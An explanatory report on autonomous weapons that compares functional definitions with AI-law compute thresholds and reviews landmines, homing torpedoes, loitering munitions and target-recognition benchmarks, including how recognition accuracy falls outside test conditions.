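# How Little Capability Lethal Autonomy Needs, and What That Means for AI Thresholds

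## What counts as an autonomous weapon and what an AI threshold measures

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have fielded such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles and shells, and diplomats have discussed limits on them at the United Nations since 2013. Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) developed separately and are much newer. Several focus on the models that take the most computation to train, because lawmakers expect the most serious dangers to appear in those models first.

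A weapon that picks its own target can run on a computer costing a few hundred dollars, with software far too small to reach the thresholds in AI laws. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, counts three civilians who died in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 among the victims of such weapons. Whether their exclusion is a gap in AI law or a matter for other laws depends on what makes a weapon autonomous and what an AI threshold measures.

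### A definition by function

The most widely cited definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs how American forces develop and use these systems. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." To engage a target is to attack it. A weapon still counts if an operator is watching and can call off the attack, as long as the weapon needs no further input to proceed. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version said "human operator" and that the department dropped "human" in 2023 but otherwise kept the definition.

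The definition does not mention AI, computing power or machine learning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the directive's categories are based mainly on the operator's role in targeting decisions rather than on the weapon's sophistication. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the definition "functional, not physical" and argues for extending it to command software that assigns targets to many weapons at once. The Pentagon may consider this change, since a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave it 90 days to update the directive.

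Other definitions exist, and states disagree about them. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026) reports that none is universally accepted and that most of the literature treats autonomy as a spectrum. A mine arguably fits the American definition, since its own sensor sets it off long after the person who laid it has left. The Department of Defense explicitly excludes mines from the directive, along with unguided munitions and cyber capabilities.

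### Find, identify, choose, attack

An attack can be split into four tasks: finding an object, identifying what kind of thing it is (such as a tank, a bus, or a radar), choosing to attack that particular object, and carrying out the attack, from steering to detonation. A person or a machine can do all four, and many modern weapons divide them between the two.

Under the American definition, only the third task determines whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. The Department of Defense still calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it acquires, tracks and identifies potential targets, points them out to an operator, and times the shot, provided that the operator keeps control over which targets to engage.

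*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law and security journal Just Security, discusses several weapons that show the range. All four in the table are loitering munitions or close relatives of them. These expendable flying weapons can wait over an area until they or their operators find a target.

| Weapon | Find | Identify | Choose | Attack |
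|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 (US), earlier versions | Operator | Operator | Operator | Weapon, in the final dive |
| Altius 600 and 700 (US), as the maker described their use in 2023 | Weapon | Weapon | Operator | Weapon |
| Harpy (Israel), early 1990s | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon |
| V2U (Russia), as reported in 2025 | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon |

The Switchblade's row is a case of terminal guidance, automatic steering over the last stretch of flight. The operator flies the weapon and uses its camera to find, identify and choose a target. The weapon can then keep chasing that target even if the radio link drops. This helps against jamming and makes the weapon far more likely to hit, but it automates only the attack. News reports about "AI drones" often leave out that the operator chose the target, and a drone with terminal guidance may look identical from the ground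 to one that finds and chooses its own targets.

The boundary is less clear when an operator chooses a group. Under the directive, an operator may select a "specific target group," such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and the weapon may then attack its members. A general class, such as any tank of a certain model, does not qualify. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether anyone has chosen the ones they hit. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the directive's first version, addressed a related problem by requiring that a semi-autonomous weapon aboard an unmanned platform not pick new targets for itself after losing contact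 with its operator.

According to Just Security, the Altius can carry out the whole mission alone, but its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each engagement. It therefore seems to fit both of the directive's definitions. An autonomous system is one that "can" select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous system is one "intended" to engage only targets an operator has selected. In practice the department looks at intended use. One way for a weapon to avoid the extra review for autonomous weapons is to be semi-autonomous, with no mode in which its users intend it to choose targets itself. Two identical drones can therefore fall into different legal categories because of a setting or a standing order.

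### How a machine recognizes a target

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software or circuitry that detects objects in sensor data and determines whether they match a type of target. It does two of the four tasks, finding and identifying. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 study by Boulanin and Verbruggen for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, dates the technology to the 1970s, long before large neural networks.

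The process starts with a sensor reading, such as the brightness of each point in a thermal image or the strength of a radar echo. In the next step, detection, the software looks for a patch that stands out from its surroundings, such as a warm blob on a cool road, but does not yet identify what it is.

The software then compares the patch with a target profile, the set of sensor readings or features that the weapon treats as a target. Some profiles are simple. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organization PAX, describes how the Goalkeeper and Phalanx guns, which defend ships against missiles, look for munitions or projectiles in the sky. Other profiles are statistical patterns that a machine-learning model has extracted from thousands of labeled pictures, and nobody can write these down in a sentence.

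The comparison produces a confidence score, often a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance that the match is correct only if someone has checked the scores against known cases in similar terrain and weather. Finally, the system compares the score with a cut-off, reporting a match if the score is above it and ignoring the object if it is below.

When a weapon under an operator's control finds a match, a box appears on a screen and a person chooses what to attack. In an autonomous weapon, the match triggers the attack, perhaps after another rule has ranked several matches. This largely explains why lethal autonomy needs so little computing. Choosing is the step that matters most morally and legally, but once the system has identified possible targets, it can "choose" by checking whether one number is larger than another. Taking the person out removes a check on the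 system's mistakes but does not require a more capable system.

People still make decisions about such a weapon, but earlier and in less detail. For the loitering weapons that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed, humans set the loitering time, the area and the category of target in advance.

### Misses and false alarms

ATR makes two kinds of error. A miss is a real target that scores below the cut-off, and a false alarm is a non-target that scores above it. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but increases misses, as some invented numbers show.

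Suppose a weapon searches an area that holds 50 tanks and 1,000 other vehicles. With a low cut-off, it flags 45 tanks and 100 other vehicles, so it misses 10 percent of the tanks and has a false-alarm rate (the share of non-targets it flags) of 10 percent. With a higher cut-off, it flags 30 tanks and 10 other vehicles, so it misses 40 percent of the tanks, but its false-alarm rate falls to 1 percent. The share of flagged vehicles that are tanks matters more to people on the ground, and it rises from 31 percent (45 of 145) at the low cut-off to 75 percent (30 of 40) at the higher one.

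Where the weapon is used matters as much as its software. If the same weapon, on the stricter setting, flies over an area with 5 tanks and 1,000 other vehicles, it will flag about 3 tanks and, as before, about 10 other vehicles. More than three quarters of its targets will then be mistakes, even though its program and error rates are the same. A commander can therefore learn rather little from a false-alarm rate measured on a test range without some idea of how rare real targets are where the weapon is going.

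To reduce both errors at once, engineers have to separate the scores of targets and non-targets further, with a better sensor or recognizer. An easier scene also separates them. Clutter and bad weather bring the scores closer together, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that ATR performance deteriorated rapidly under both.

People set the cut-off by judging which error is worse. A ship's crew with a missile seconds away will accept false alarms that would be intolerable over a town. The Department of Defense also accepts some errors. Its directive calls for reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives." The drafters did not quantify "acceptable," but they added that the goal is not to seek the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

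Some wrongful attacks involve no false alarm. Kayser and Pletsch point out that people's status under the law of war changes with context and conduct. A soldier who has just surrendered may give much the same sensor reading as a minute earlier, so the attack would be unlawful even though the recognizer had correctly identified a soldier.

### Three kinds of trigger

Any rule about dangerous technology needs something to set it off, and rules on AI and weapons use three different things.

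A compute threshold is a rule that applies when a model's training compute, or a chip's performance, passes a set number. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A legislature might, for example, require developers to report any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a figure similar to those in current laws. Compute thresholds are practical because a developer can estimate the number before training begins, and nobody has to agree on what the finished model can do.

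A capability threshold applies when tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon. An AI company might promise to hold back a model that reaches the threshold. This kind of threshold measures the danger more directly, but it only works if someone thinks of the dangerous thing, designs a test for it and runs that test on the right system.

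A function-based rule, such as Directive 3000.09, applies to a system because of what it does or what people use it for, whatever its size or intelligence. If a weapon can select and engage targets by itself, the Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve it before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding. This review applies whether the weapon runs on hand-written rules or a neural network. The main exceptions are supervised systems that protect bases, ships and vehicles by striking incoming objects.

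A law about weapons that select their own targets does not have to define which systems count as AI, which is very hard to do. Kayser and Pletsch quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the digital thermostat, which has one rule for turning the heater off when it is too hot and another for turning it on when it is too cold. Russell asks whether such a device becomes AI at 17 rules or at 20, and sees only a continuum from very simple agents to very complex ones. A law that applies to "AI systems" has to set a cutoff somewhere on that continuum.

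However, function is harder to check from outside than training compute, which leaves records and bills. An inspector who examined an Altius could establish what it can do, but not whether its users will insist on approving each strike. Function-based rules can also cover few actors. The directive applies only to the US Department of Defense, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

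### What "capability" means

Much of the confusion over AI thresholds and weapons comes from using the word "capability" for at least three different quantities. General intelligence is the range of tasks a system can handle, including unfamiliar ones. Skill at one task is narrower, for instance how reliably software tells a tank from a bus. Power to cause harm depends on much besides software, including the warhead, the number of weapons, where people send them, and whether anyone can stop them in time.

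An AI system's skill at a task, its general intelligence and its capacity for harm can vary separately. A chess program is highly skilled at one task but cannot hurt anyone. The Harpy of the early 1990s could home in on radar emitters and destroy them, but had no other use. A large language model has more general intelligence than either but is not itself armed. Lower skill can even increase harm, because a warhead guided by a poor target recognizer with a loose cut-off endangers more bystanders than one guided by a good recognizer.

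Training compute is a rough guide to general intelligence, at least among general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It is a poor guide to skill at one task, because a small model can become good at a single job, and it is almost useless for estimating the harm a weapon can do. A legislature that sets a compute threshold has in effect chosen to focus on general intelligence rather than task skill or harm, whether or not anyone said so in the debate.

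The same ambiguity affects the dispute about whether fully autonomous weapons exist yet. A CSIS paper states that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy," meaning autonomy aboard the drone itself, and that Russia's V2U has come closest, though it later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Just Security, by contrast, presents the V2U as a working example of the Pentagon's definition, reportedly able to perceive, select and engage targets with no operator involved. The two may disagree partly about the facts, since public information about the V2U comes largely from Ukrainian intelligence. But CSIS also uses a stricter standard, under which the machine takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and works out how best to strike it. The Pentagon's directive requires only that the weapon can select and engage targets, so a drone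 could qualify even if it followed a fixed route and often misidentified targets.

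## Weapons that chose their targets before machine learning

Whether or not the V2U meets CSIS's strict standard, other weapons met the Pentagon's looser one long before militaries used neural networks to recognize targets. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a 2026 interview, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz says about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. Simpler devices that arguably fit the definition are even older. Engineers designed all five of the examples below before modern machine learning took hold, and they range from a simple switch to a missile that compares radar images.

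### Landmines

An antipersonnel landmine typically senses the pressure of a foot or the pull on a wire and explodes if that force exceeds a fixed mechanical threshold. It cannot recognize what applied the force, so it has about as little intelligence as a weapon that selects its own victims can have.

A child, a farmer or a soldier can set off a landmine. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) calls mines inherently indiscriminate because nobody can aim one at a specific person. A mine also cannot detect that a war has ended, so it may kill someone decades later.

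The campaign's yearly casualty count gives a rough measure of the harm such a simple device can do. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press story on the latest edition, reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025. About 84 percent of them were civilians, and half of those civilians were children. The total was 10 percent higher than in 2024, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the toll to new use, production and acquisition of antipersonnel mines. The Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives at least 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured. The researchers presumably could not establish whether the other 44 people survived.

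These figures overstate the harm from mines in one respect, since they include shells and bombs that failed to explode when fired or dropped. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), the previous edition, separates the two. It attributes 1,540 of the 6,279 casualties in 2024 to manufactured antipersonnel mines and another 2,077 to improvised mines that the victim sets off. Together that is 58 percent, before counting antivehicle mines. If the share was similar in 2025, mines killed or injured about 4,000 people that year. The true number is probably higher, because the Monitor counts only the casualties its researchers can record.

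Myanmar, where both sides in the civil war lay mines, had 1,891 casualties in 2025, the most of any country. Syria had 1,602, up more than 50 percent, as people went home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024. Many of the people who laid the devices in Syria had probably stopped fighting by the time returning families found them.

Mines do this much harm because there are so many of them and they last so long. Parties to the 1997 treaty that bans antipersonnel mines have destroyed more than 55 million from their stockpiles alone. Mines did not have to get better at recognizing targets to cause this much harm, and some ability to recognize targets would have reduced it.

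### The torpedo that attacked what it heard

During the Second World War the United States built the Mk 24, a torpedo nicknamed Fido that could steer itself toward a submarine. It was the first mass-produced American weapon with autonomous functions for engaging targets, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. An aircraft dropped it near where a submarine had just dived. Microphones on the torpedo picked up propeller noise, and its circuits compared the loudness on different sides and turned it toward the louder one.

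The Mk 24 torpedo had no stored description of a submarine. The idea, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Navy's Use of Torpedoes*, was that "the torpedo attacked what it heard." *Navy's Use of Torpedoes* credits the Mk 24 with about 15 percent of the enemy submarines sunk from 1943 to the end of the war. An article from the Naval Submarine League reports that the Navy cut its order from 10,000 to 4,000 because the torpedo was so successful.

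Any vessel with running propellers could attract the torpedo. The same article describes an early prototype that, once fired, began homing toward a distant fishing boat and was never recovered. Engineers could not easily have built a torpedo to distinguish a fishing boat from a submarine, so they used depth instead. The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* explains that a "ceiling switch" turned off the homing system whenever the torpedo rose above a preset depth, such as 40 feet, which kept surface ships mostly safe. Torpedoes that submarines fired at escort ships had the reverse, a floor switch, to protect the launching submarine.

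Allied commanders also barred their aircraft from dropping homing torpedoes when working with friendly surface ships against submarines. These precautions were not perfect, and a homing torpedo once chased HMS Biter, a British escort carrier. The Allies exploited the same weakness in Germany's acoustic torpedoes. Their ships towed noisemakers to draw off the torpedoes, which could not tell a loud decoy from a ship.

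### The Harpy

Israel developed the Harpy in the late 1980s and early 1990s to destroy the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, it flies to an area its users have set in advance, switches on a seeker that detects radio waves from radars, and dives at a source that matches its target profile. If it finds none, it destroys itself.

Anti-radar missiles already existed, but they had little time to search. Kelsey Atherton's *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, published by Brookings, compares the Harpy with the American HARM missile, which has about four and a half minutes and 55 miles between launch and impact. A Harpy can search for two and a half hours and travel more than 300 miles. An aircraft crew needs a good idea of where a radar is before firing a HARM, but a Harpy can search for one that nobody has located.

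A radar is an unusually easy target to recognize because it must broadcast to work, and its signal differs from those of most civilian equipment. But the Harpy detects only the signal, so it cannot distinguish a radar in a desert from one beside an apartment building, or detect that the crew has just surrendered. A crew may escape by switching off its radar, but the radar then stops guiding missiles, which may be all the attacker wanted.

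The Harpy is probably the most commonly cited example of an existing autonomous weapon, but Bode and Watts (2023) note in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded systems like it in an autonomous mode. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe only an autonomous mode for the original Harpy, so the uncertainty may be about its successors, or about whether anyone has fired the original in war.

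More is known about the Harop, an upgrade that an operator can also control. Azerbaijan used it in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 to hit six Armenian military targets, including artillery, air defenses and a bus full of volunteers. Azerbaijani forces reportedly kept an operator in control of each attack. Loitering munitions also heavily damaged Armenia's older air defenses in the 2020 war over the same region, but that is evidence that loitering munitions are effective, not that autonomous targeting is.

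### Shells that look for tanks

A sensor-fuzed munition searches the ground below for a vehicle and fires at it from above. The Swedish-French BONUS and the German SMArt 155 are artillery shells of this kind that entered service around 2000. Each shell releases two submunitions over an area where the gunners expect armored vehicles. Each submunition spins as it falls, so its sensors sweep the ground in a narrowing spiral.

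BONUS and SMArt 155 submunitions both measure heat. BONUS also has a laser that measures the height and outline of objects, and SMArt 155 has a radar that helps distinguish metal from soil. The submunition compares these readings with a profile of an armored vehicle and attacks if they match. Otherwise it destroys itself. Requiring both sensors' readings to match rules out many objects that could pass a check by one sensor alone, such as a campfire, which is hot but flat, or a cold metal shed.

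However, the profile describes only a vehicle, so a submunition cannot distinguish one side's tanks from the other's. It can also attack a tank whose crew has climbed out to surrender, because the engine is still warm. The gunners therefore have to know who is in the area before they fire. Ukraine has used both shells against Russian armor since 2022.

### Brimstone

The British Brimstone missile comes closest to recognizing targets in the everyday sense. Most guided missiles go after a target that a person has already picked. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that operators can instead give Brimstone a target area and a type of target, and that in 2017 its dual-mode version was the only operational guided munition that could select targets this way.

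Before launch, the operator sets the area in which Brimstone may attack and parameters such as altitude and minimum time of flight. The missile's radar then forms high-resolution images of objects on the ground, and its software compares them with the signature of an armored vehicle, reportedly rejecting buses, cars and buildings. Missiles fired together can coordinate to avoid hitting the same vehicle, unless the crew wants them to.

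A missile that can reject buses is an advance on a mine or a torpedo. But an armored vehicle that belongs to a friendly force, or that its crew has abandoned, can look much like a legitimate target on radar. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that the operator has to judge whether there are friendly forces or civilians in the area and program the missile accordingly.

British forces have used Brimstone both with and without a person picking out each target. The original version had only radar, and the rules of engagement in Afghanistan called for a person to identify the target, so in about 2008 Britain added a laser mode that let the crew point one out. In Libya in September 2011, two British aircraft reportedly fired about two dozen of the radar-only missiles at a column of armored vehicles in the desert near Sabha and destroyed seven or eight of them. That situation was close to what Brimstone's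 designers had in mind during the Cold War, unlike an Afghan road with pickup trucks on it.

### Whether such weapons select anything

Many specialists would object that none of these weapons selects a target. The think tank CEPA distinguishes autonomous weapons from automatic ones, which carry out fixed functions against selected categories of target and cannot deviate from their purpose. CEPA considers the behavior of automatic weapons deterministic and therefore predictable, and counts mines and traditional homing munitions among them. On this view, only the person who laid a mine made a choice.

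Watts told a British parliamentary committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that the Pentagon's directive treats homing munitions as semi-autonomous. Boulanin and Verbruggen think it debatable whether guided munitions belong in the discussion of autonomous weapons, because in the vast majority of cases people have assigned the target and the weapon only has to reach it.

The objection is persuasive for a missile fired at a tank that the pilot can see. It is weaker for a mine, because nobody can predict who will step on it, even though anyone can predict what it will then do. Bode and Watts raise the same kind of unpredictability about where, when and against whom loitering munitions will use force. This unpredictability does not necessarily increase with the complexity of a weapon's program, and simplifying the program does not remove it.

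Determinism also doesn't distinguish old weapons from new ones. A trained neural network ordinarily gives the same image the same score every time, because it is a fixed calculation. If deterministic weapons could not select targets, neither could a drone that used such a network to hunt people, and few who make the objection would accept that.

Lawmakers have generally judged weapons by their effect. The Landmine Monitor defines an antipersonnel mine by what sets it off, so a homemade device counts if a person's presence or contact makes it explode, whatever is inside. The law of war gives those who plan and launch an attack duties concerning whom it is likely to hit.

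Under the Pentagon's directive, homing munitions that lock on to a target after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that make it likely that the seeker, when it switches on, will have in view only targets an operator has selected. The classification therefore depends on how tightly the crew limits the search, as well as on what the missile can do.

### What stood in for intelligence

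Such limits are also the main reason these weapons could work with so little ability to recognize anything. The table compares how long each weapon can wait or search, how much ground or water it covers, and what else could set it off. The figures are approximate.

| Weapon | Longest wait or search | Area or distance | What else can give the same reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel mine | Decades | One spot | Anyone who walks there |
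| Mk 24 torpedo | 10 to 15 minutes | 2 miles of travel | Other vessels below the depth setting |
| Harpy | 2.5 hours | Over 300 miles of travel | Other radars of a similar kind |
| BONUS | Seconds | Up to 8 acres | Friendly or abandoned armor |
| Brimstone | One flight | An area the crew sets | Friendly or abandoned armor |

Apart from the mine, each weapon in the table targets something civilians rarely own or operate, such as a submarine, an air-defense radar or a tank. Its sensor can be crude because nearly everything that fits the target profile is military.

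Defensive weapons benefit even more from this. Boulanin and Verbruggen counted 17 models of active protection system, which shoot down rockets and missiles on their way to a tank. All 17 can detect a projectile, track it and fire without human input, since a crew could not react in time. They identify threats by speed and trajectory, and almost no civilian object approaches a tank as fast as an anti-tank missile. Israel's Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties in the 2014 Gaza conflict, though these systems have seen little combat. At longer ranges, threats are harder to distinguish from other aircraft, and American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

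Limiting where a weapon searches can make it more accurate by changing the mix of objects it meets. On its loose setting, the invented recognizer from the discussion of false alarms flags 90 percent of tanks and 10 percent of other vehicles. If a commander confines it to a stretch of front with 20 tanks and 10 other vehicles, it will flag 18 tanks and one other vehicle, so about 95 percent of its targets will be tanks. When it flew over 5 tanks and 1,000 other vehicles, fewer than a quarter of its targets were tanks, even on the strict setting, which cut the false-alarm rate tenfold to 1 percent.

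Time matters because the mix of targets and other people or objects in an area changes. Gunners who fire a BONUS shell need to predict correctly who will be in a small area for the next minute or so. The crew that launches a Harpy has to do this for a much larger area over several hours, which is tolerable mainly because radars are so distinctive. Nobody who lays a mine can predict who will use a footpath over the following decades. The mine covers the smallest area of any weapon in the table, but it has no time limit and almost no limit on the type of target, and it is the one whose victims are mostly civilians.

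Within such limits, a weapon with little intelligence can be reasonably discriminating if the people who set the limits know a lot about the place they are sending it. The weapon cannot compensate if those people know little or do not care.

Armed forces seem to have understood this. In Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey, users of loitering munitions that could work with or without an operator appeared to choose the fully autonomous mode only against air defenses. For armored vehicles and other high-value targets, they seemed to prefer having an operator who could call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Germany, Britain and the United States all started work on autonomous loitering weapons and then canceled them, for reasons that included cost, technical trouble and controversy over letting a machine pick targets. The US Air Force was also reportedly reluctant to have a weapon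 it could not control at all times.

Robotic sentry guns are a harder case because they target people. South Korea's Super aEgis II finds them by heat and movement and cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian. Some legal experts argue that this makes fully autonomous use unlawful anywhere. Others think it could be lawful in a place like the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas, where it is reasonable to assume that no civilians are present. This second view in effect relies on a fence and a warning sign to keep civilians out, instead of on the gun to recognize them. The gun's maker, DODAAM, originally built it to fire on its own, but prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company says every current user has set it to require a person's approval before firing.

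Bode and Watts want to turn such habits into law. They recommend controls on how long and over what area these weapons may operate. They would ban the use of autonomous weapons in populated areas and ban any that target people, limiting other targets to objects that are military by nature. They would also keep machine learning out of the targeting functions of loitering munitions. Most of these rules would have permitted the use of a Harpy over a desert but prohibited laying a mine on a footpath.

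But many of these limits are set by the user rather than built into the weapon. The ceiling switch was part of the torpedo, while only an order prohibited dropping it near friendly ships. A commander can enlarge the search area without changing the weapon's code, and newer weapons make larger areas practical. The latest version of the Harpy, for example, can stay in the air for nine hours.

The limits also make the weapons less useful militarily, because they rule out every target that looks civilian. A Brimstone that rejects buses would not have attacked the bus full of volunteers that Azerbaijan hit with a Harop in 2016. An operator reportedly controlled that strike, and neither a radar signature nor a heat reading could have shown who the passengers were. Armies that want to attack trucks, pickups or individual soldiers without an operator have to find them among similar civilian vehicles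 or among civilians. Signatures don't help much with that, so the weapon needs a good recognizer.

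## How well target recognition works in tests and in the field

The accuracy of target recognition software depends heavily on the test conditions. For several years, software has identified the correct vehicle type about 99 percent of the time on the best-known benchmark for military vehicles. When the scene, viewing angle or weather changed, similar software was often right less than half the time.

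### Ten vehicles on flat grass

The benchmark is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of synthetic aperture radar images that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory released in the late 1990s. This type of radar builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path, and it works at night and through cloud. The images show ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 tank, a truck and a bulldozer. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) calls MSTAR a key academic benchmark of the past three decades, and researchers still test new kinds of model on it.

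In the standard MSTAR test, a program learns from 3,671 images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal, then names the vehicles in 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Programs scored high early on because the two sets of images are so alike. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduces a newer dataset, reports that MSTAR's vehicles stand in a flat grass scene and that most of the public images come from those two angles.

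The standard test also leaves out detection, which *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes as one of the two key stages of recognition. Every MSTAR image has a vehicle of one of the ten listed types at its center, so a score of 99 percent doesn't measure how often the software would mistake a bus or a farm building for a tank.

### Recognizing the grass

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested how much of the 99 percent comes from the vehicle. Shaya blacked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, then trained and tested a modern image network on what remained. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It scored 99.1 percent with complete images and 98.5 percent with the vehicle but almost no background.

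A recognition system can identify a tank from the grass around it if the grass looks slightly different for each type of vehicle and stays the same between training and testing. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, found that the texture of the ground, and the strength of the vehicle's echo relative to it, were similar in the training and test images. Specialists have known about the problem since at least 2004, when Schumacher and colleagues began showing that several recognition methods owed their high scores to the shared background. In a later experiment that Shaya cites, Belloni and colleagues erased the ground only after a network was trained, and its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent.

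More varied data may not solve this problem. The ATRNet-STAR dataset covers 40 models of civilian vehicle in five scenes, at four angles. The table shows Shaya's results on both datasets. The angle tests used far fewer training images than the other ATRNet-STAR tests, so the right comparison for them is the row with no change of angle.

| Change between training and testing | Accuracy | Guessing |
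|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, 2 degrees of angle | 99.1% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes and angles | 90.8% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR angle tests, no change of angle | 83–89% | 2.5% |
| Nearest training angle 15 degrees away | 57% | 2.5% |
| Nearest training angle 30 degrees away | 39% | 2.5% |
| Nearest training angle 45 degrees away | 26% | 2.5% |

Shaya tested the network on new factory, urban and woodland scenes after it had learned from vehicles on sandstone and bare soil. Erasing the background raised its accuracy from 22.8 to 30.8 percent, so the background had been causing some of its errors. The size of the drop in accuracy is more informative than the final score, because telling apart 40 models of car, van and truck is harder than telling a tank from a car, and a weapon with this network would not necessarily be wrong three quarters of the time.

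Armies modify their vehicles all the time, which can also make them harder to recognize. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes a harder MSTAR test that varies the version of the T-72 and of the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle. Pierson (2026) is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies satellite and aerial imagery for the US government. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson considers computer vision mature for spotting changes and following objects over time. But targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, and Pierson warns that labeled images for this are hard to obtain and that models trained on fixed datasets can quickly become obsolete.

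Target recognition can be less accurate when only some vehicles lack training images from a given angle than when all of them do. Shaya trained a network on images of most vehicles at the test angle but left out a few, for which the nearest training angle was 45 degrees away. Accuracy on those few was 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when no vehicle had training images at the test angle. The network classified most of the left-out vehicles as types it had been trained on at that angle. A military image library probably has similar gaps, because some vehicles are much easier to photograph than others, and a network could mistake an unfamiliar civilian truck for a familiar military one.

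Pretraining on more radar data did not fix this. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, matched the ordinary network's 99.1 percent on MSTAR. With the vehicle erased from the images, it still scored 79.2 percent, higher than the ordinary network. On new scenes it scored 16.8 percent. In the dataset's own benchmark, SARATR-X scores slightly higher than the ordinary network on new scenes, but still below 20 percent.

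### An algorithm that was confidently wrong

The US Air Force had the angle problem with an experimental targeting program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reports how Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described the test. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time," while its confidence was 90 percent. He blamed the people who had chosen the training data.

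Simpson worried more about the false confidence than the low accuracy, with good reason. A confidence cut-off protects bystanders only if wrong matches tend to score lower than right ones. If wrong matches score around 0.9, raising the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.8 will stop hardly any of them. An operator who sees "90 percent" next to a box on the screen also has little reason to look again.

Simpson did not say how many images the test used or whether the errors were misses or false alarms. Later accounts are more definite than his remarks allow. Toh and Ayoub (2026) write in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, that the system correctly detected missile threats only 25 percent of the time. Military Times wrote in 2026 that it scored 25 percent "in real conditions," although Simpson was talking about a test of experimental software. A general's brief remarks from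 five years ago would be weak evidence by themselves, but Shaya's experiments make them more believable because they show a similar collapse in performance, from a similar cause, under controlled conditions.

### Maven and the soldiers

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses AI to find and identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone video and satellite images. An autonomous weapon would also need to do this, but Maven is not one, because people decide what to attack.

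Early accuracy figures for Project Maven seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the project's first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week after its combat trials began in December 2017. But Kraus (2026), reviewing the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Even after a contractor helped them get some use out of it, more than half of its detections were wrong.

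Both figures could be right. Software may correctly identify 80 percent of the vehicles and people in a video and still produce mostly false detections if the camera spends most of its time over scrub and rocks.

In the best-known comparison with people, from 2024, Maven's tools correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions, while soldiers managed 84 percent, according to Toh and Ayoub, who cite Bloomberg. In snow, the software's accuracy dropped to 30 percent. Toh and Ayoub give no false-alarm rates and no figure for soldiers in snow, who presumably also did worse. Without false-alarm rates, we can't tell how often the software mistook other vehicles for tanks.

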